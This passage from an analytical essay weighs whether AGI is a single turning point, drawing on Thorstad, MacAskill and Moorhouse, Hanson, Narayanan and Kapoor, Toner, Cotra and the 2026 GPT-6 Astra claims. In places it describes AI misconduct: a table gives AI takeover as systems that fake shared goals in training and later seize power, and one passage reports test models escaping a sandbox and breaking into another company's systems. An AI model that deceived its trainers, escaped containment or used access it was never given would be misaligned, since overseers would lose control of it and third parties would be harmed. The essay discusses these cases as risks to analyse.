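A permanent order could also bring permanent safety. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many people who think this risk is high today expect it to fall for good if humanity survives the next few centuries. This view is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan thought civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to limit its use, and that those that learn in time become safe.

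The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a simple model in which the risk of extinction is the same in every century. Call this risk *r*. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum of these chances:

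(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it comes to 0.999 / 0.001 = 999 centuries. People who think the risk is 20% and will stay there should therefore expect a short future, so surviving this century is worth less than they may suppose.

The result changes if humanity is in a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in every century after that. Humanity then has a 64% chance of reaching the safe period, and the expected number of further centuries rises from 4 to about 641. Thorstad calculates the value, under these assumptions, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The table gives that value in centuries of human life, counting every century as equally valuable.

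| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.1 centuries. The cut becomes hugely valuable only if the risk soon falls a long way and stays low. If the safe period lasts ten centuries and the risk then returns to 20%, perhaps because of a new technology, the expected number of further centuries drops from 641 to about 10.

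Thorstad examines several reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none sufficient. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no detailed argument that it will become wise enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies may spend more on safety. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, and Thorstad notes that people who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters, but those who think existential risk is high attribute little of it to such disasters. One of them, the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total existential risk at one in six. If new technology makes the present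 dangerous, future technology could make later centuries even more dangerous.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage existential risks, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. He therefore has not refuted this argument, which the lock-in view supports. But the body would have to avoid becoming a disaster itself, and his figures imply that it would also need to be in place within a few centuries, prevent nearly all disasters caused by people, and keep doing so whatever anyone invented.

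### One hurdle or many

Another view is that humanity will face a series of times of perils rather than a single one. Michael Nielsen (2024) describes gaining technology's benefits safely as a recurring challenge, and lists genetic engineering, nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces alongside superintelligence. Some of these could force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges.

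Suppose AGI is the only dangerous transition and humanity has a 5% chance of failing it. Humanity then has a 95% chance of coming through. If it faces ten such transitions and the risks are independent, its chance of passing them all is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If AGI is the only dangerous transition and carries a 5% risk of failure, making it completely safe would raise the chance of success from 95% to 100%. If it is one of ten transitions, each with an independent 5% risk, making AGI completely safe would raise the chance of passing all ten only from 60% to 63%. To have a 95% chance of passing all ten, people would have to reduce the risk of each one to about 0.5%.

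Someone who expects AGI to fix a lasting order can reply that the risks of the transitions are not independent. If handling AGI well reduced the risk of each later transition to 0.5%, humanity's chance of getting through all ten would be about 91%, and AGI would account for more than half of the remaining risk. A good world order might do this by banning dangerous weapons everywhere. But a badly designed order could lead to the same mistake at every later transition, with nobody outside it able to correct it. People who expect many transitions can therefore still treat AGI as the most important, but they need a reason to think that handling it well would make the later ones safer.

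A related debate is about the "hinge of history" hypothesis, which holds that people today live at an especially influential time. MacAskill has argued against assuming that the present is the most influential time. He reasons that if civilisation lasts for thousands of centuries, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this one to matter most, and that later generations will probably know more about how to use their influence well. Critics have replied that influence is more likely to come early, because extinction or lock-in would leave later generations with less to decide. This reply is strong if lock-in is likely soon, but otherwise later periods could matter as much as this one, or more.

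In a 2025 essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much better or worse it could turn out, to fall by about a third this century, which would leave about two-thirds in 2100. Most of the fall would come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

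## The view that AGI is the first of several transformations

If about two-thirds of that variance remains in 2100, much will still be undecided even if AGI arrives well before then. Some people therefore expect AGI to be the first of several large changes, each bringing its own decisions.

### DeepMind's series of changes

Genewein and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps expect a series of transformative changes as AI helps to produce breakthroughs across science and technology, rather than the single change commonly expected when human-level machines arrive. They describe four ways AI could keep improving after AGI, and so keep making new things possible: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems working together, and recursive self-improvement. They find no obstacle that would clearly block all four.

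They hedge almost all of this. They say that nobody can rule out further acceleration, and that the single-step picture "could be inaccurate". They call their judgements about the routes and obstacles highly uncertain, and they don't think anyone can yet forecast reliably how fast AI will improve or where it will stop. They also assume that people will solve alignment well enough, which they warn is a large assumption.

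The claim about society has the least support. Genewein and colleagues write mainly about technology and leave most of its social effects to other researchers. They don't say what the later transformations would be, or argue that any of them would be as large as the first. Someone could accept that AI will keep improving and still think that society will change most when machines first become able to do most work.

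### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a fuller argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They begin by imagining that every discovery, invention and new idea from 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The United States would have started the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who helped make the American decisions in that crisis, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

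New technology would not make people think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their old timetables. The same events would therefore not simply happen sooner, as they would if everything sped up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think AI will probably cause an acceleration like this, because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. The effective number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, doubling in about 18 years. By their 2025 estimate, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, doubling in less than three months. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. They get the 25-fold figure by multiplying the roughly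 tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability by the roughly 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models.

Even this growth has little effect while AI does little of the research. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1. A year later people do 104 and AI does 25, and a year after that people do 108 and AI does 625. Total research effort rises by about 28% in the first year and more than fivefold in the second. Scientists could therefore see only a modest benefit from AI until shortly before it does more research than they do.

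The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too high. At the more cautious growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, the number of AI systems that companies can run would grow about tenfold a year. After ten years, companies could run about ten billion copies for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

It matters more whether the extra copies would do useful research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, and accept that others may disagree. Their decade of rapid progress starts only when AI can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. In 2025 they thought this was likely within two decades and possible much sooner.

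### Fast progress without recursive self-improvement

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research on AI software would make AI progress accelerate, but their argument doesn't require it.

In their conservative scenario, shortages of electrical power have stopped training runs from growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and no self-accelerating loop begins. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI doubles every year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Over a decade that comes to

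5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million times

To work out how much growth they need, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In this model, growth of 4% a year in research effort improves technology by about 1.25% a year. To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace:

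21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times

MacAskill and Moorhouse round this figure up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, because research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments. Even so, the conservative scenario provides about a thousand times more growth than is needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. They conclude that such a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

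The extra factor of ten is the easiest number to doubt. It roughly matches a model in which more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though with diminishing returns. But no amount of thinking will shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields don't set the average, so large gains in faster ones such as mathematics could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. People would notice this progress much less than they noticed the progress of the last century, however.

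Uneven progress strengthens the case for a series of transformations. If AI transforms software first, then materials and much later medicine, the effects will probably arrive at different times, whereas they might arrive together if every field advanced at the same pace.

A century of progress in a decade might not include a transformation as large as the industrial revolution, since it isn't clear that anything between 1925 and 2025 was that large. But people did develop nuclear weapons in that century, and then had to make decisions about them that could have ended in catastrophe. The argument is therefore better evidence that people will face many hard decisions than that society will be transformed several times.

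### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly care about hard decisions. They count a development as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They measure that value on a scale from immediate, painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. They list nine kinds of challenge and add a tenth for any they have missed.

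| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems pretend to share people's goals during training and seize power later |
| Highly destructive technologies | One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit in a single large aircraft hangar |
| Concentration of power | A leading country or company builds huge solar farms on the high seas before anyone can object |
| Lock-in of values | A government commits itself irrevocably to retaliating against any attack |
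| AI agents and digital minds | If each AI had one vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would gain the most political power |
| Space governance | One country takes most of the Solar System's resources and comes to dominate the others without attacking them |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety or ethics grow faster than careful ones |
| Damage to public reasoning | People become so wary of AI persuasion that they also reject good advice |
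| Abundance | There is enough wealth for everyone, but a few people keep it |
| Unknown challenges | Technologies and ideas that nobody has yet imagined |

Even peaceful inventions could belong on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if nuclear fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 25°C.

The length of the list doesn't show how much will remain at stake after AGI, because the threshold for inclusion is so low. Ten challenges that each only just qualified would together affect about 1% of the future's value, while AI takeover alone might put far more than that at risk. Several entries are also closely tied to AGI. AI takeover, the rights of digital minds and the use of AI to concentrate power could be parts of a single, difficult transition. Engineered diseases, molecular manufacturing and space settlement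 are better evidence for a series of transformations, because they involve separate technologies and people could handle AGI well but still mishandle any of them.

### Whether the series begins before AGI

AGI may not be the first transformation. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that less capable AI could change the world a great deal before AGI arrives, and describes three possible paths.

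On one path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion, and AGI arrives in a world much like today's. On another, AI takes on longer and longer tasks and speeds up most industries, along with research that still needs people. By the time AGI arrives, many people have lost their jobs and different groups may hold power, but the world has had practice handling AI systems that act on their own. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and work together. Governments facing AGI will then understand their situation better than any government can now if this goes well, but will be misled by their AI tools if it goes badly.

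Forethought offers several reasons to expect large changes before AGI. Today's systems already seem close to being able to cause them. Technology rarely improves in sudden jumps, so AI somewhat weaker than AGI will probably exist first, and people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. The main reply is that AI developers may get from such systems to AGI too quickly for anything else to spread. Forethought accepts that if AGI does come this early in the series, it would make more sense to leave the other transformations to superintelligent AI.

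Sudden jumps are rare, so weaker systems will probably come before AGI, but this doesn't show whether they will have ten years to change society or six months. The early changes may also be fairly small. Forethought expects AI tools for reasoning and decision-making to have effects on the scale of social media at first, and to matter as much as literacy or liberal democracy only later. There is a good case that society will change noticeably before AGI, but a weaker one that the change will be as large as the industrial revolution.

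### Hanson's growth modes

A different argument for further transformations comes from economic history. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described world output as a sequence of growth modes in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Within each mode, the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Every so often a new mode takes over and growth becomes far faster. Rounded, his figures are:

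| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If the next mode speeds up growth as much as industry did, the economy will double every three months, or about every 20 days if the speedup is as large as farming's.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines the next mode beginning when people learn to run detailed copies of human brains on computers. These copies, which he calls ems, do nearly all the work, and the economy doubles roughly every month. He suggests that this era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. His growth data help explain this short estimate, because each earlier mode multiplied world output by a few hundred. That takes about eight doublings, or about eight months at one doubling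 a month.

Hanson presents the historical pattern as weak evidence, with good reason. It includes three modes and only two changes between them, one almost five times as large as the other. Two cases can't show how much such changes normally vary, so the next one could easily fall outside the range from 20 days to three months. Even the number of modes depends on how one fits the data. Hanson found that a sum of four exponential curves also fit well, and Roodman fitted much of the same history with a single accelerating curve that has no separate modes.

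The pattern is even weaker evidence that another mode will follow the next one. Hunting and farming both gave way to something faster, but we can count them as finished modes only because they were replaced. If there is a last mode, people living in it couldn't tell that it was the last by looking at the earlier ones.

The claim that the next mode will be short is easier to defend. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people produce energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Energy use could therefore double a little over forty times before it matched the Sun's whole output. If energy use grew in step with an economy that doubled every month, it would reach that level in under four years. Growth that fast must soon end, but a long period of slow growth could follow. Hanson's argument therefore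 supports a short burst of change better than it supports a series of transformations.

### What experts have said about progress after human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey that asked experts how soon much more capable AI would follow human-level AI. About 31% of those invited responded, 170 people in all. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Assuming such AI is built, the median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty.

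The median estimate for within thirty years was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so the overall figure partly reflects whom Müller and Bostrom asked. The survey also predates the systems that people now argue about. Fewer than 40% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI, as one of the approaches likely to contribute most.

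In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts put similar questions to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The median estimate was an 80% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within the same period.

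On these figures, most of the experts expected AI to keep improving well beyond human level, but few expected this to happen almost at once. Their forecasts count against the idea that AI progress ends with AGI. But neither survey covered how many later changes would be transformative, and expertise in machine learning doesn't necessarily help anyone predict them.

### Whether a fast series is really one event

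Someone who sees AGI as a single turning point can reply that if all these changes arrive within a few years, we may as well call them one event. Historians do this when they group steam power, factories and railways together as the industrial revolution. The disagreement wouldn't matter much if it were only about how finely to divide a period of change.

How far the reply succeeds depends on how fast the changes come compared with how fast people can respond. If ten grand challenges arrived over ten years, a government could learn something from each before it faced the next, even if a treaty took two years to negotiate and several problems overlapped. If all ten arrived within one year, human institutions could hardly finish discussing one challenge before several others were under way. At a hundred times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last about three hours. Institutions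 would have to do nearly everything useful beforehand, so the series would in effect be one event for them.

A rapid series of transformations might not seem like a single event to the machines. A typical em (brain emulation) in Hanson's scenario thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so a two-year era would feel to it like two thousand years. AI systems that fast could study one change, debate it and prepare for the next while their human owners were still learning about the first. People who wanted a say in later decisions would then have to decide in advance which ones AI could make for them.

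People would need to prepare differently for a series of transformations than for a single event, even if the series were very fast. A government that expected one event might put all its effort into alignment and have no plan for engineered diseases or claims to the Moon.

The order of the changes could also matter, and Forethought thinks people may be able to influence it by speeding up some technologies more than others. For example, if AI greatly improves public reasoning before countries begin to claim territory in space, they could use that help to agree on fair rules. If the claims come first, the same help may come too late to do much. The order would stop mattering only if the changes came so quickly that no human or machine could use what they had learned from one before the next.

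## The view that AGI is not a threshold

The three views described so far all treat AGI's arrival as an important event. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving and to change the economy over several decades. But they doubt that anything in particular will happen when a system becomes good enough for people to call it AGI.

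The term "normal technology" sounds more dismissive than intended. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also applies it to electricity and the internet. Electricity changed nearly every industry, so someone can hold this view and still expect AI to be transformative. The paper objects to treating AI as a separate, highly autonomous species that will bring either utopia or catastrophe.

### The contrast with the atomic bomb

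In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) think AGI will be neither as obvious nor as sudden as the atomic bomb, though many people expect it to be. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it had immediate effects. It helped to end the Second World War quickly and changed relations between countries for the long term.

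Kapoor and Narayanan wrote soon after OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use tools while it reasons, which some commentators had already called AGI. They imagine a much better system built in the same way. It could find any page it needed, and if someone asked it to play chess, it would download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. It would arguably meet several definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn from experience unless its developers retrained it, so if one user taught it to work with a new software library, the next user would have to teach it again. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it would still fail badly at many real-world tasks.

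They expect no sudden shock to the economy because firms need time to build products, train staff and reorganise work, which took decades with electricity and computing. They say AGI could "maybe" raise growth to 10% a year eventually, but they think this would depend on laws, institutions and politics as well as technology. They argue that steam power alone was not enough to cause an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had it and did not industrialise.

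Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the idea that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly outside government, and they don't think anyone can keep secrets on that scale. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they think a lead of months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. MacAskill's argument for a decisive lead assumes faster-than-exponential growth, which could make a few months very important, so the two sides disagree mainly about how fast change will happen.

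Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI for a later essay, which is a large omission from an argument about world power. Governments can use a new weapon long before an economy reorganises around a new technology. The United States, for example, dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after first testing one.

### Three kinds of definition

Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI has many definitions because people care about its effects but have to define it by the properties of a system, and a system's effects depend heavily on how people use it. Both find a serious fault in each of the usual approaches to defining AGI.

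Some definitions of AGI are based on impact. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such systems would certainly matter, but nobody could test for them in a laboratory, because their performance at work depends on the world as much as on the system. For example, an AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless people let it run large experiments on patients, and Kapoor and Narayanan think people shouldn't and won't allow that. People would find out whether AI could do most jobs only by trying it in most jobs, and by then they would already be living with the effects.

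Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect or plans as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they look for signs of it in behaviour, most famously with the Turing test. Developers then build systems that pass without the humanlike qualities the test was supposed to reveal. AI could also transform society long before it resembled a person in every respect.

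The most common definitions of AGI rely on scores in controlled tests. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question about human-machine parity that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can raise such scores without making their systems more useful.

This last criticism shows that current benchmarks are poor guides to real-world effects, but better tests might detect those effects. Narayanan describes some in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. His group is trying to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their capability, and he would like more studies that give a tool to some people and withhold it from others. With good enough tests, people could get warning of large effects even if nobody agreed to call the system AGI.

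Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a declaration of AGI gives businesses no reason to change their plans and governments no reason to change their policies. They oppose a "Manhattan Project for AGI" because nobody could tell when it had succeeded or how much more to spend. They also warn that companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, since investors may have valued them partly on that promise. Hanna and Bender (2025) are more hostile in *The Myth of AGI*, where they argue that the term's vagueness helps technology companies collect private and public money while avoiding accountability.

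### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan think that many warnings about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is a property of the system, its ability to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is the ability to change the world and depends on what people allow the system to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software, which are capabilities. But he also describes it as ordering materials and directing experiments, which it could do only if people gave it the means.

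A model with the skill to move money between accounts is much less dangerous if it can only advise a bank clerk than if it can make the transfers itself. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore think people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect companies to have strong business reasons for doing so, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

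This is the weakest part of their case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI had not decided to give them that access. Capability and power are still different, but a capable enough system may be able to use its capability to gain power.

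Narayanan had already told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He would rather society faced the problem first with weak models and strengthened its defences as models improved. That policy is sensible, but anyone who adopts it accepts that developers won't always control how much power their systems have.

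Competition could also weaken human control. Cotra described a future in which human chief executives formally remain in charge but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan agreed that "we're definitely headed for that world". He compared it to the way companies now depend on the internet, expected it to take decades, and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. But if firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, business incentives may eventually discourage human oversight.

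### The exception for recursive self-improvement

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. AI research has bottlenecks, including the cost of computing and the need to collect data from the real world. Researchers also crowd into popular ideas and neglect ones that might produce a breakthrough. Even if AI methods improved very fast, people would still need time to put them to use. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement could have some sudden effects. They want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

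Definitions of AGI wouldn't provide that warning, because AGI could arrive long before recursive self-improvement or long after it. A system that matched the median skilled adult at most tasks would meet DeepMind's standard for Competent AGI but might not be good enough to replace a leading AI researcher. Conversely, a system that excelled at AI research but did poorly at law or accounting might start an intelligence explosion without being AGI.

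This concession makes the argument narrower than the essay's subtitle, according to which no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If self-improvement could have sudden effects, there may be such a threshold, but "AGI" is the wrong name for it.

Narayanan has since given the exception more prominence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He adds that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, which leaves room for other sudden effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will study, among other things, how likely self-improvement is. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect the pace of change to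 depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do.

### Naming the trigger instead

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, also wants people to stop treating AGI as a milestone. She thinks the term was useful in the early 2000s, when researchers wanted to contrast general systems with ones that could only filter spam or read zip codes. She compares the concept to a cloud, which people can point at from a distance without agreeing on its edges. Today's best systems are inside the cloud because they meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others.

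AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it may meet some definitions of AGI long before it meets others. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

Toner finds that people use "AGI" to make two different claims. One is that AI will cause a phase change, after which life will be very different. The other is that AI is nowhere near its ceiling. AI could have a long way to improve after AGI, and something other than AGI could cause a phase change. But someone who hears that AGI has arrived and sees little change may conclude that both claims were wrong.

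She suggests that people who expect a phase change should name what they think will trigger it and explain why. She offers four possibilities:

| Trigger | What might follow |
|---|---|
| AI does all AI research and development | An intelligence explosion |
| AI becomes as adaptable as people | Massive and permanent job losses |
| AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with people |
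| AI becomes conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People should treat AI very differently |

People who only mean that AI can still get much better could talk about superintelligence, which Toner thinks is still far enough away for a vague word to be useful. They could also describe a vivid result, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

Some of her triggers are no clearer than AGI. For example, people may never agree on whether an AI is conscious. But each trigger comes with a reason to expect a particular change, and people can look for evidence for or against that reason. Someone worried about jobs would watch how quickly AI learns unfamiliar work, while someone worried about an intelligence explosion would watch how much AI research still needs people.

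Cotra develops the third trigger in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, a set of AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. The AI systems would have to repair all of this as it wore out, replace scarce materials and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. At the start of 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

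The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run the power grid wouldn't count if people still did the repairs and it couldn't get enough robots to replace them. Cotra thinks this makes the forecast more useful. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their work within a couple of years of when that becomes possible, and says that anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of diffusion suggests a much longer delay.

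Cotra's milestone, the point at which AI could kill everyone without also destroying itself, could come too late to serve as a warning, though. She expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them. She also thinks AI could take over the world while it still needed people for physical work. She doesn't want anyone to wait for the milestone before taking precautions.

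### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, reports that OpenAI did not claim to have reached AGI on its launch page, and that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him.

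Much of the debate concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Players have to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward selected notes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The difference fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point that what a model achieves depends on the setting people put it in.

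ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When the benchmark came out, he had said that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, since real life is far more open-ended than a set of games.

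Others disagreed, some claiming more and some less. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, called Astra AGI but had already said in March that AGI existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester declared the arrival of "competent AGI", meaning a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind's level of the same name requires much more. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the system impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

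Another test, from OpenAI's charter, is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business tasks that involve several applications. That was more than double its predecessor's score, but it hardly shows that Astra meets the charter's test.

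Kapoor and Narayanan were right that AGI would not be obvious in the way the atomic bomb was. Toner had already found serious people claiming that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Brockman acknowledged that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined had not come. He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about the time of Astra's release, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's view that people can identify AGI only in retrospect.

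Their claim that a declaration calls for no action is harder to test, because so much happened over the next few weeks. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, and that leading technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Jay Clayton then became the US government's "AI czar" at the head of a new taskforce, Zvi reports in *AI #189*. In November, Zvi described OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models and Anthropic's initial public offering in *AI #195*.

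The timing doesn't show whether Brockman's words influenced any of these decisions, but OpenAI's reasons for holding models back were more specific than AGI. It withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment, and it had earlier slowed the release of Astra itself after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. This supports Toner's advice to name the trigger, and it shows that some capability thresholds call for action.

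A few months is too short a time to show whether AGI's effects will be slow. Siegler, a technology writer, replied to Brockman that "nothing is going to change overnight". Someone who expects AGI to cause an upheaval can agree with Siegler and add that Astra isn't AGI.

### Whether a vague boundary can still be dangerous

A boundary can be vague and still be dangerous to cross. For example, no exact number of cases turns an outbreak into an epidemic. Suppose cases double every three days, and one doctor would call it an epidemic at 5,000 cases and another at 50,000. They would disagree for about ten days, but their disagreement wouldn't slow the spread, and ten days later there would be about 500,000 cases. Similarly, people could still be arguing about whether AI had reached human level when it was already far beyond that level.

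This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI must be harmless because nobody can define it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow and manageable effects for other reasons, so their case depends on whether those reasons are right.

Cotra challenged them in her conversation with Narayanan. She fears that AI companies will use their best systems almost entirely to develop superintelligence, so that the rest of the world sees little change at first and then a great deal within a few years. She also thinks average adoption rates are a poor guide to the danger. AI may take decades to reach the most cautious hospitals and law firms, but a disaster could begin with the first group to use it destructively, and regulation wouldn't hold that group back.

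Narayanan replied that he expects progress to be continuous by default, and that people can make it more so by measuring the right things. Without some measure tied to the real world, he said, the argument for costly precautions has the same structure as an argument for preparing for aliens to land tomorrow. He also named evidence that would count against his view, such as AI that learned mainly from games and simulations and then did well at messy real-world tasks, or a reliable shopping agent, even a slow and expensive one.

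He accepts that a specific danger could justify a pause. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials, but could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't use a freely available model instead.

Narayanan also said that if attackers began to gain more from AI than defenders did in cybersecurity, it might be time to consider where to slow down. He saw no sign of this in 2025. In October 2026, Zvi's *AI #191* described what was probably the worst day so far in the history of cybersecurity. A critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, leaked a day before the fix was ready, and several unrelated incidents happened at the same time. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether attackers are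 gaining more from AI than defenders. To track how that balance was changing, Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016.

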